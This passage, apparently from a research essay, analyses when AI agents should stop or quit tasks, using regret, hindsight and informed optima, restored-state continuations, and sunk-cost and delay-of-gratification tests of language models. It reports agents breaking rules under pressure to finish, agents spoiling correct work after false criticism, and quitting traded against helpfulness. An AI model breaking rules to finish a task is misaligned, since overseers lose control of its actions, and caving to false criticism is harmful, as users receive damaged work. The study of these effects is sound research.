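Compared with no mention of quitting, the strict instructions to quit raised safety by an average of 0.39 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. Merely allowing agents to quit raised safety by 0.17. Under the strict instructions, Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72% of the tasks, and its safety rating rose from 1.02 to 2.23 while its helpfulness hardly changed. GPT-4o quit 58%, gaining 0.97 in safety but losing 0.31 in helpfulness, which is a net improvement only if a point of safety is worth more than about a third of a point of helpfulness.

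These averages do not prove that each quit was right, or that quitting caused all of the improvement. Llama 3.3 70B's average safety rating rose by 0.12, but it quit fewer than 3% of its tasks. Even if every quit had raised the rating from 0 to 3, quitting would have added only 0.08 to the average. The strict instructions may also have made agents more careful while they worked, or the ratings may have varied by chance. Restoring the states in which agents quit and making them continue would show how much harm the quitting itself prevented.

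### Adding up the wrong decisions

An agent that could have stopped at several points has made several decisions, and some matter more than others. In *Scores Are Not Decisions*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove a result that divides regret among such decisions. They study how many tools to give an agent before it starts work, but the arithmetic also applies to stopping during a task.

At each point, they calculate the gap between the reward for stopping there and the reward for stopping at the best later point. If the gap is positive or zero, the right decision is to stop. If it is negative, the right decision is to continue. Then:

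regret = the sum of the gaps, ignoring their signs, at every point where the agent decided wrongly.

Suppose the continuations in the earlier example go on for longer, each call costs 0.002, and the average scores are as follows.

| Extra calls | Average score | Score minus price of calls | Gap | Right decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | −0.07 | continue |
| 50 | 0.55 | 0.45 | −0.02 | continue |
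| 100 | 0.67 | 0.47 | +0.06 | stop |
| 150 | 0.71 | 0.41 | +0.09 | stop |
| 200 | 0.72 | 0.32 | | |

The best plan is to use 100 more calls. An agent that stops immediately makes one wrong decision and loses 0.07. An agent that uses all 200 calls makes two correct decisions and two wrong ones, and loses 0.06 + 0.09 = 0.15. Counting correct decisions would rank the second agent higher, even though it lost about twice as much.

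Most of the second agent's regret comes from its decision to continue at 150 calls, so a change that made it stop there would bring more than half the benefit of perfect timing.

### What the agent could have known

Feng and colleagues calculate these gaps after the fact, from a record of which tools each task needed. This gives a hindsight optimum, which uses information the agent didn't have. Only an informed optimum, the best an agent could do with what it could see at the time, is a fair standard for judging its decisions.

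Restoring a saved state does not remove hindsight entirely. Averaging over several continuations reduces the effect of luck, but every continuation starts with the same facts hidden from the agent. If a file the agent needs does not exist, every continuation will fail, and stopping will look wise even if the agent had no reason to suspect a problem.

Imagine ten tasks that look the same to an agent when it has reached a score of 0.40. In five of them, 50 more calls raise the score to 0.70. In the other five, a missing file keeps it at 0.40. Making the calls subtracts 0.10 from the net score in every task. Someone who knew about the files would continue in the first five tasks, for 0.60 each, and stop in the others, for an average of 0.50. The agent can't tell the tasks apart, so it should continue in all ten and earn an average of 0.45. Its regret is then zero by the informed standard but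 0.05 per task by the hindsight standard, even though it could not have done better with what it knew.

The experimenter therefore has to estimate an informed optimum by averaging over many tasks that look alike at the stopping point. Feng and colleagues also show that a rule trained on their gaps, with larger gaps counting for more, should stop when the average gap, given what the rule can see, is at least zero. This is close to an informed optimum but can favour continuing too much, because each gap assumes that the agent will later stop at the best point for that particular task. Suppose stopping now earns 0.40. In half of the tasks, stopping after 50 calls earns 0.60 and stopping after 100 earns 0.10, and in the other half these figures are reversed. The average gap is 0.40 − 0.60 = −0.20, which favours continuing. But an agent that learns nothing along the way about which kind of task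 it has can expect only 0.35 from either length, so it should stop now.

On a set of 67 customer-service tasks, stopping each task at the best point, chosen in hindsight, earned an average of 0.513. The rule that Feng and colleagues trained earned 0.400, and giving every task the same number of tools earned at most 0.300. The rule therefore closed almost half the gap between the best fixed number and the hindsight result. It is unknown how much of the remaining 0.113 a better rule could gain, because part of it depends on information that no rule could have.

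The coding agents studied by Cim and colleagues show how much the two standards can differ. In the main tests, stopping each successful run at its first correct repair would have saved a median of 35–60% of its steps. But the agents couldn't see the tests that decided whether a repair was correct. With Qwen3-Coder on a set of Python tasks, always handing in the first edit would have solved about 36% of the tasks instead of 44%. The first edit was already correct in 82% of the runs that ever reached a correct repair, but most runs never reached one. Some of the checking that looks wasteful in hindsight was therefore worth doing unless steps were expensive.

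### What recorded runs can show

Restoring agents takes a lot of resources, but in some cases old recordings can replace it. Manzoor and colleagues had 11,627 recorded sales calls, 5.5% of which ended in a sale. Their software only listens, so waiting doesn't change the conversation. A full recording therefore shows exactly what would have happened if the software had waited at any earlier point.

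The average call lasted 195 seconds and produced 0.055 sales, so a second was worth about 0.00028 sales. The longest successful call took almost 52 minutes, or about 0.87 sales' worth of time, so even that call was worth finishing for one sale. In hindsight, the best policy is therefore to leave every failed call at the first opportunity and complete every successful one.

During a call, the language model trained on these hindsight decisions must decide from the conversation so far. If the call is likely to last another two minutes, that time is worth 0.034 sales. A seller whose only choices are to leave now or stay to the end should therefore leave when the chance of a sale is below 3.4%.

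Letting the model quit calls after 60 or 90 seconds saved 36% of call time. The researchers estimate that total sales would rise by 33% if salespeople spent that time on similar new calls. They assume that the model kept 128 of the original 132 sales, though the figure in the paper's introduction is 130. Adding a chance to quit at 30 seconds saved 54% of call time and raised the estimate to 37%. Both estimates depend on there being enough equally promising customers to call.

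In *GainCtrl*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to language-model agents that can attempt a task several times and keep their best result. They estimate the average improvement still to come, counting zero for any attempt that ends below the best result so far. In the example with 20 continuations, this average is 0.19, because the two that ruin the work count as zero instead of −0.40. If only the final version counted, the right figure would be the ordinary average gain of 0.15.

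Their software learned to predict this improvement from recorded runs in simulations of a shop, a home and science experiments. It ends an attempt when the predicted improvement is at or below a threshold. The researchers chose the threshold that used the fewest tokens on practice tasks while lowering the average score by at most 2%.

They then tested three models on 200 new tasks in each environment, with up to 15 attempts per task. The software saved 37–73% of the tokens and kept 95.5–98.8% of the score. In six of the nine combinations of model and environment, the loss exceeded the intended 2%, so a threshold that works on practice tasks may be somewhat too aggressive on new ones. The threshold also doesn't depend on how much work remains, so an expected gain of 0.05 leads to the same decision whether it would take two more steps or eighteen. A rule based on price would treat the two cases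 differently.

Neither study can show that someone stopped too early, because the recordings end when the salesperson or agent stops. If a salesperson hung up after two minutes, the recording cannot show whether a third minute would have brought a sale. Recordings can show that an agent should have stopped sooner, but finding out whether it should have continued requires running it for longer.

### Does the push to continue change the agent?

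An agent that has submitted its work will not normally continue without a new message, and that message may change its behaviour. For example, "Your work is incomplete" gives the agent information it did not have when it stopped, and may also prompt unnecessary changes. According to *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026), agents damage correct work when someone falsely tells them it is wrong.

Pressure to finish can also make agents break rules. In *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) found that this pressure raised the rate of violations across four models from 29.2% to 58.3% on tasks that were impossible to complete without breaking a rule. A forced continuation might therefore score higher by breaking rules that the original agent had good reason to follow.

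*Unfinished-Bench* (2026) uses a partial remedy. Its software sends agents back to work up to six times, but each message begins with a notice that it is automatic and does not come from the user. The instructions explain this notice in advance, so an agent has less reason to read the message as a complaint or as permission to go further. A stopping test could use the same notice with neutral wording, such as "You have budget left and may continue or submit again." An agent that expects another chance may stop sooner, so an experimenter who explains the notice in advance should also explain it in the runs that measure when the agent stops.

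Sending the same continuation message to agents that have already finished correctly would measure how much damage the message does by itself. If it lowers the score of finished work by 0.04 on average, the score after a forced continuation probably understates what the agent could have scored by continuing on its own.

The experimenter can also avoid the message by restoring the state just before the agent submitted its work and letting it choose again. Language models choose partly at random, so the agent may continue in some replays and stop in others. The replays in which it continues show what happens when it does so unprompted. They may overstate the benefit of continuing, though, because an agent that happens to think of a new approach is more likely both to continue and to succeed.

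Whether the message gives the agent new information matters most. Encouragement to use its existing abilities adds no information, so it is compatible with the calculation. A hint that a hidden test has failed is incompatible with it, because the agent did not have that information when it decided to stop.

### How many continuations are enough?

Twenty continuations give only a rough estimate. In the example, the average gain of 0.15 has a standard error of about 0.06, so the true gain could plausibly be from 0.03 to 0.27, and the break-even price from 0.0006 to 0.0054. At a price of 0.002, the experimenter would need about 120 continuations to be reasonably confident that this one stop was a mistake.

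In *RESCUE*, a study of simulated robots, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) reduced the work by running four continuations from each saved state and increasing the number to 16 only where the result was close to the threshold. They also estimated the chance of success cautiously, so two successes out of four did not count as a 50% chance. In one group of 66 failed runs, only 14 had any saved state from which simply continuing had at least a 50% chance of success by this estimate. This caution is reasonable when deciding whether a robot can still recover, but a test of early stopping that used it would miss some stops that were mistakes.

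In the same study, the robots could stop an attempt and start again, which saves time if the attempt was going to fail but wastes an attempt that would have succeeded. Most attempts succeeded, so even a detector that caught every failure would have to stop fewer than about 2–3% of the successful attempts, or the robots would do better never stopping early.

Small samples also produce measured regret when the true regret is zero. Suppose stopping and continuing have equal value, and an experimenter runs four continuations from each stop. If she calls a stop a mistake whenever the continuations score higher, and records the difference as regret, she will find an average regret of about 0.05 by chance alone.

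In *Runaway is Ashamed, But Helpful*, Lu, Ding and colleagues (2025) ran each task with and without ways for the agent to exit early. Their measure counted any loss of progress but treated a gain as zero. When Llama 3.1 70B did household tasks with two such ways to exit, its average progress rose from 81.1% to 84.0%, yet the measure recorded a loss of 5.8 points. To avoid this problem, an experimenter can use half of the continuations to pick the best length and the other half to estimate its value.

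An experimenter comparing two instructions or two prices can reduce the noise by pairing runs. In *Continuation-Guided LLM Evolution of Program Policies and Goal Compilers in Craftax* (2026), different programs continue a game from the same saved states with the same random events, so luck in the game affects them equally. Language models add randomness that the experimenter often can't control, so *RippleCP* (2026), a study of coding agents, repeats comparisons that give unstable results and keeps the contradictory ones.

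Judging an agent's general habit takes far fewer continuations per stop than judging one decision. With 200 early stops and four continuations from each, the errors largely cancel out in the average. The experimenter could estimate fairly well how much the agent loses by stopping early, although she could not say which stops were mistakes.

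## What does a gap from the optimum show about an agent's goals?

If restored runs show that an agent loses a lot of reward by stopping early, the agent did not behave like a maximizer of the stated reward. It may still have the goal the experimenter gave it, because an agent with that goal can fall short in several ways.

### What the inference assumes

The experimenter reasons that an agent with the goal would quit at the optimal quit point, and that this agent quit somewhere else, so it lacks the goal. Her first step requires four further premises:

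1. The agent understood the payoffs.
2. It believed the stated chances.
3. It had the ability she assumed.
4. It faced no costs or benefits apart from the stated ones.

A gap therefore shows that at least one of the five assumptions (the goal and the four premises) is false, but not which one.

All four can fail in practice. Claude Haiku 4.5 left many questions unanswered until researchers explained the scoring. People in the button experiment had good reason to doubt the stated odds, which were false. The PPO agent wandered between patches, so a formula based on straight-line travel gave the wrong leaving time. And if developers have trained a model to be brief, each extra step may carry a penalty that is not in the task description.

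The third premise also covers judgement about when to stop, as well as skill at the task. An agent may be good at solving puzzles but bad at working out when to give up on one. A capability-conditioned baseline accounts for its success rate at puzzles but not for this weakness.

### How a hidden cost can explain a quitting time

In the earlier example of a puzzle that may be impossible, each try deducts 1 point, a solution earns 20, and agent C should quit after five failures.

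Suppose C quits after two failures. Its next try would have won 1.97 points on average, and the try before that was worth 2.47. A hidden cost of 1.2 points per try would raise the total cost to 2.2, making this exactly the right time to quit. If C instead quit after eight failures, a hidden benefit of 0.6 points per try would justify that too. As with the discount factor in the patch tasks, an experimenter who can choose the hidden cost after seeing the result can make almost any single quitting time look optimal.

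She can do the same with beliefs. If C thought the puzzle had only a 0.25 chance of being solvable, instead of the true 0.5, C should quit after two failures even with no hidden cost.

Some hidden payoffs are plausible. *Motivational Reasons for Biased Decisions* discusses people who stuck with a solution they had worked on even when another option gave them a better chance of winning money. This was a mistake if their only goal was to win the money, but abandoning their own work might have made them feel incompetent, so the choice may have served another goal.

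It is too easy to explain a single quitting time by a hidden cost. The explanation becomes testable if the hidden cost must stay the same when the experimenter changes something else.

### Changing one thing at a time

The table shows how many failures it would take for each of four agents to quit. All of them have C's ability, and a zero means the agent never starts.

| Prize and deduction per try | No hidden cost | Hidden cost of 1.2 per try | Believes the puzzle has a 0.25 chance of being solvable | Always stops after two failures |
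|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 20 and 1 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 40 and 1 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 200 and 10 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 |

With a prize of 20, the agent with a hidden cost, the pessimist and the fixed rule all quit after two failures. Doubling the prize identifies the fixed rule, because the other two agents should try longer. Multiplying both the prize and the deduction by ten distinguishes the agent with a hidden cost from the pessimist. A hidden cost of 1.2 hardly matters when each try deducts 10, but the pessimist should quit at the same point as before. This test works only if the hidden cost does not grow with the stakes.

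The experimenter can make similar predictions for other changes. If C could collect 5 points by quitting, it should do so after four failures instead of five. Wikenheiser and Redish (2012), in *Sunk costs account for rats’ decisions on an intertemporal foraging task*, used six sets of delays at three feeders to vary how much a rat gave up by waiting at any one of them.

Other changes should have no effect. Money already spent is gone whether the agent continues or quits, so it should not affect the decision. Continuing because of such spending is the sunk-cost fallacy. *Experience that Much Work Produces Many Reinforcers Makes the Sunk Cost Fallacy* retells a well-known scenario by Arkes and Blumer in which an airline company has almost finished developing a plane that radar cannot detect when a competitor starts selling a better and cheaper one. Many people chose to spend the last 10% of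 the research budget anyway.

Past work can still matter if it changes how much work remains. *Macphail (1987) Revisited* describes a test in which pigeons had a 50% chance of getting food after 10 pecks and otherwise needed 40, 80 or 160. They could start a new trial at any time. A pigeon that always gave up after 10 pecks would need about 20 pecks per reward. Continuing would take at least 30 more, so the pigeon should give up at that point. But a pigeon that had already made 35 pecks might be only 5 away from food and would have good reason to continue.

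A sunk-cost test therefore has to keep the remaining work the same. *Parametric shift from rational to irrational decisions in mice* does this by comparing trials on both the number of lever presses remaining and the number already made. However, mice that had already made many presses may have been keener on that trial from the start. An experimenter can avoid this problem by assigning the amount of past work at random.

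People may continue past the optimal quitting point because they don't want to feel wasteful, the kind of motive described in *The feeling of throwing good money after bad*, or because they have committed themselves publicly. *Capuchin and rhesus monkeys show sunk cost effects in a psychomotor task* reports similar persistence in animals that are unlikely to worry about public commitments, so this concern is probably not the whole explanation.

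### Sunk costs in language models

Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, asked gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, whether to continue failing projects. Bose took the share of responses that favoured continuing when the prompt mentioned earlier spending and subtracted the share when it did not. In people, this difference is about 35 percentage points.

The model showed almost no sunk-cost effect. Bose used twelve versions of the test, which varied the scenario, the personality assigned to the model and whether the prompt named the effect. The difference was zero in nine versions and less than 2 points in the other three. Bose also cites an earlier study of eight models that found weak or negligible effects.

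However, the prompts stated that the project had poor prospects and that abandoning it was more cost-effective. The many exact zeros suggest that the model almost always abandoned the project, with or without the earlier spending. If so, a weak effect of past spending would not have shown up. A more sensitive test would use projects that are only slightly worth abandoning.

Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, tested OpenAI's o4-mini in 6,500 trials of a business investment task. In the first of four studies, either the model or a predecessor had chosen one of two company divisions to receive $10 million, and the model then divided another $20 million between the two. When the funded division had done badly, the model gave it an average of $4.65 million if the model had chosen it and $5.18 million if a predecessor had. People in the original experiment, by contrast,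 invested most when they were responsible for a bad choice. But the earlier investment was $10 million in every condition, so this study varied who was responsible for the money, not how much had already been spent.

In the second study, the model advised an executive. When the executive proposed putting more money into a division that had continued to decline, the model did not support the plan in any of 500 trials.

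The fourth study produced the opposite result. The model played a finance executive who had championed a declining division for over twenty years, and it gave that division an average of 68.95% of a $50 million budget. But the prompt also tied the executive's stock options to the division and mentioned a threatened job, a divorce and a child's tuition fees. These details changed the payoffs, so an executive with no attachment to past spending might still favour the division because of the stock options. The study had no comparison group without the stock options or the long history, so the result does not show which detail mattered. An experimenter could find out by testing all four combinations, with and without the stock options and with and without the long history.

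The third study had two copies of the model discuss the investment. Barkett and colleagues report that 99.2% of pairs escalated when the two were equals and 46.2% when one was in charge. These figures need checking, because the paper gives the same two percentages as the average share of money for one division. Two groups of nearly equal size with those averages would have an overall average of about 73%, but the paper reports 48.7%.

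The studies by Bose and by Barkett and colleagues therefore conflict less than they appear to from their most striking numbers. Without personal stakes, both models would abandon a bad investment. The large effect appeared when the prompt gave the model's character other reasons to continue. The studies also used different models, and Bose asked for a decision to continue or stop, while Barkett and colleagues asked for a division of money. However, *CogBias* (2026) cites earlier work in which language models recommended continuing failing projects when the prompt mentioned sunk costs, even though the expected value favoured stopping.

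Agents that do the work themselves may behave differently from models that answer questions about a company. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, gave search agents a record of ten earlier steps. In one version, the steps followed an unproductive line of search, and in the other, they covered unrelated documents. The records were about the same length, and the agents had 12 new tool calls in either case. The researchers then checked whether each agent ever searched in a more productive direction.

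The dead-end record made eight of nine models less likely to change direction and did not affect the ninth, MiniMax M2.5. The likelihood fell by 63.5 percentage points for Qwen3-Next and by 3.6 to 17.4 points for the other seven, including 15 for Claude Opus 5 and 5 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

This may not be a sunk-cost effect, because the dead-end record also gave the agents leads to follow. In a separate comparison, describing the same work as the agent's own or as someone else's made no detectable difference. So the agents were probably pursuing the leads in the record, not trying to justify their effort. A better test would give every agent the same evidence and vary only how many steps it had taken to find it.

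Irrelevant wording can also affect choices. Bose asked gpt-oss-120B to choose between a sure outcome and a gamble, describing the same outcomes as either gains or losses. The share of responses choosing the sure outcome differed by 2 percentage points between the two descriptions, but by 62 points when the prompt named the experiment. Naming it didn't change the payoffs, so the model may have been giving the answer it associated with the experiment. Naming the sunk-cost experiment had no such effect.

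### A marshmallow test for language models

In the Stanford marshmallow experiments, children could have a small treat at once or wait for a larger one. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung, 2026) reports 19,200 runs in which Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite faced a similar choice. At each of about 20 simulated minutes, the model could wait or eat the marshmallow, which earned 1 point and ended its run. Waiting until the end earned 2 points.

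Given these payoffs, the agent should always wait, but it ate the marshmallow in 24.1% of runs. About half of those runs ended at the first decision.

The points never changed, but the researchers also assigned the model personas, some of which were children or people who craved sweets. The odds of eating in any given minute were about 66 times as high for a child as for an adult, and 97% lower for someone neutral about sweets than for someone who craved them. When the researchers removed both kinds of persona, nearly every run lasted to the end. The personas may have changed the payoffs the model was acting on. A model that plays a child with a craving and eats at once may be following its instructions well.

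Two other changes did not alter the payoffs, and they made only a small difference to completion rates. The model completed 76.3% of runs when it could not see what other agents did and 75.4% when it could. It completed 77.6% when it could skip a self-questioning step and 74.1% when it had to use it. Seeing others eat could also be useful information to an agent that doubts the promised reward, although waiting is still better unless the agent thinks its chance of getting the 2 points is below half.

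A constant hidden cost also cannot explain every quitting time in this task. A cost of more than 0.05 per minute would justify eating at once, because 20 minutes of waiting would then outweigh the extra point. But if waiting is worthwhile at the start, it is even more so after ten minutes, when the extra point is only ten minutes away. An agent that waits and then eats must have had a rising cost, changed its beliefs or chosen partly at random. A little randomness is enough, since an agent with a 1% chance of eating each minute would eat early in 18% of 20-minute runs.

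*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) extended the test to eight models and 84,540 runs, about 17% of which ended early. Seeing other agents had almost no effect on how often the models ate. Another model sorted the reasons the agents wrote just before eating. Confusion about the rules accounted for 1.6% and fatigue for 10.6%, though fatigue's share rose to 19.7% in the last few minutes. If these reasons were accurate, confusion would mean that the agent had misunderstood the payoffs, and fatigue would mean that it faced a hidden burden. But the stated reasons may not be the real causes, and they partly reflected the role the agent was playing. Child personas mostly gave impulsive reasons, while senior personas mostly weighed pros and cons.

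### Matching the optimum without a goal

The opposite mistake is to treat a gap of zero as proof of a goal. In the puzzle with a prize of 10, a program that always stops after two failures matches the normative baseline, but it would also stop after two failures if there were no prize. When the prize is 40, the same program's expected reward is 37% below the optimum.

A change exposes a timer only if it moves the optimum. Doubling the budget from 20 tries to 40, for example, would not expose one here, because C should quit after five failures in either case. Testing a few conditions is not always enough either, since a programmer could store the right answer for each one. The experimenter needs combinations of prize, price and chance that the agent has not met before.

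### Counting steps or lost reward

For C, with the original prize of 20, quitting after four failures lowers the expected reward from 4.43 to 4.33, and quitting after six lowers it to 4.35, a loss of only about 2% in either case. A hidden penalty of 0.2 per try would make quitting after four the best choice, so such a small gap is very weak evidence about goals.

A score based on steps would count these mistakes as a third as large as a three-step gap. Regret compares them more accurately. Quitting three failures too early loses 1.18 points, while quitting three too late loses 0.58.

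If reward is nearly flat across all possible quitting times, every agent has low regret, even one that quits at a preset time. Low regret is evidence of a goal only if an agent without that goal would have lost much more. Everitt and colleagues make a similar comparison by scoring an agent's improvement over random actions.

Regret still depends on the four premises. An agent with a hidden cost of 1.2 per try has a regret of 1.18 when it quits after two failures, even though quitting then is the best choice given all its costs.

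### Sensible adjustment or full use of ability?

For Everitt and colleagues, pursuing a goal fully means making full use of one's abilities. Another view is that an agent pursues a goal if it adjusts sensibly when the value or likelihood of success changes. The psychology that Everitt and colleagues review offers some support for this view. Psychologists distinguish goal-directed behaviour, which depends on the value of its outcome, from habits, which depend on it less. In a devaluation test, for example, an experimenter makes a reward less desirable and checks whether the animal stops working for it.

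The two views can rank agents differently. Suppose one agent has a hidden cost of 1.2 per try, and another always quits after five failures. With prizes of 10, 20 and 40, the first quits after zero, two and five failures. Its total regret is about 2.45, compared with 1.00 for the second. Judged by regret alone, the second agent seems to pursue the prize more fully, even though the prize doesn't affect when it quits.

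Adjustment is therefore the better test of whether an agent has a goal at all. Requiring near-optimal behaviour would also rule out many people, who often wait several seconds too long for money they clearly want. But requiring only a change in the right direction is too weak, because a simple rule such as "try longer if the prize is a large number" would pass. The agent should respond to several factors, by roughly the calculated amounts, and ignore changes that do not affect its prospects.

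How fully an agent uses its ability is a separate question, and it matters more to someone who needs the work finished. Even for that person, the highest score is not always desirable. Everitt and colleagues point out that many ethical principles require goal-directedness to be partial. For example, it is good to make money, but not by fraud. An agent that stops when fraud is the only way left to earn more may still have the goal of making money.
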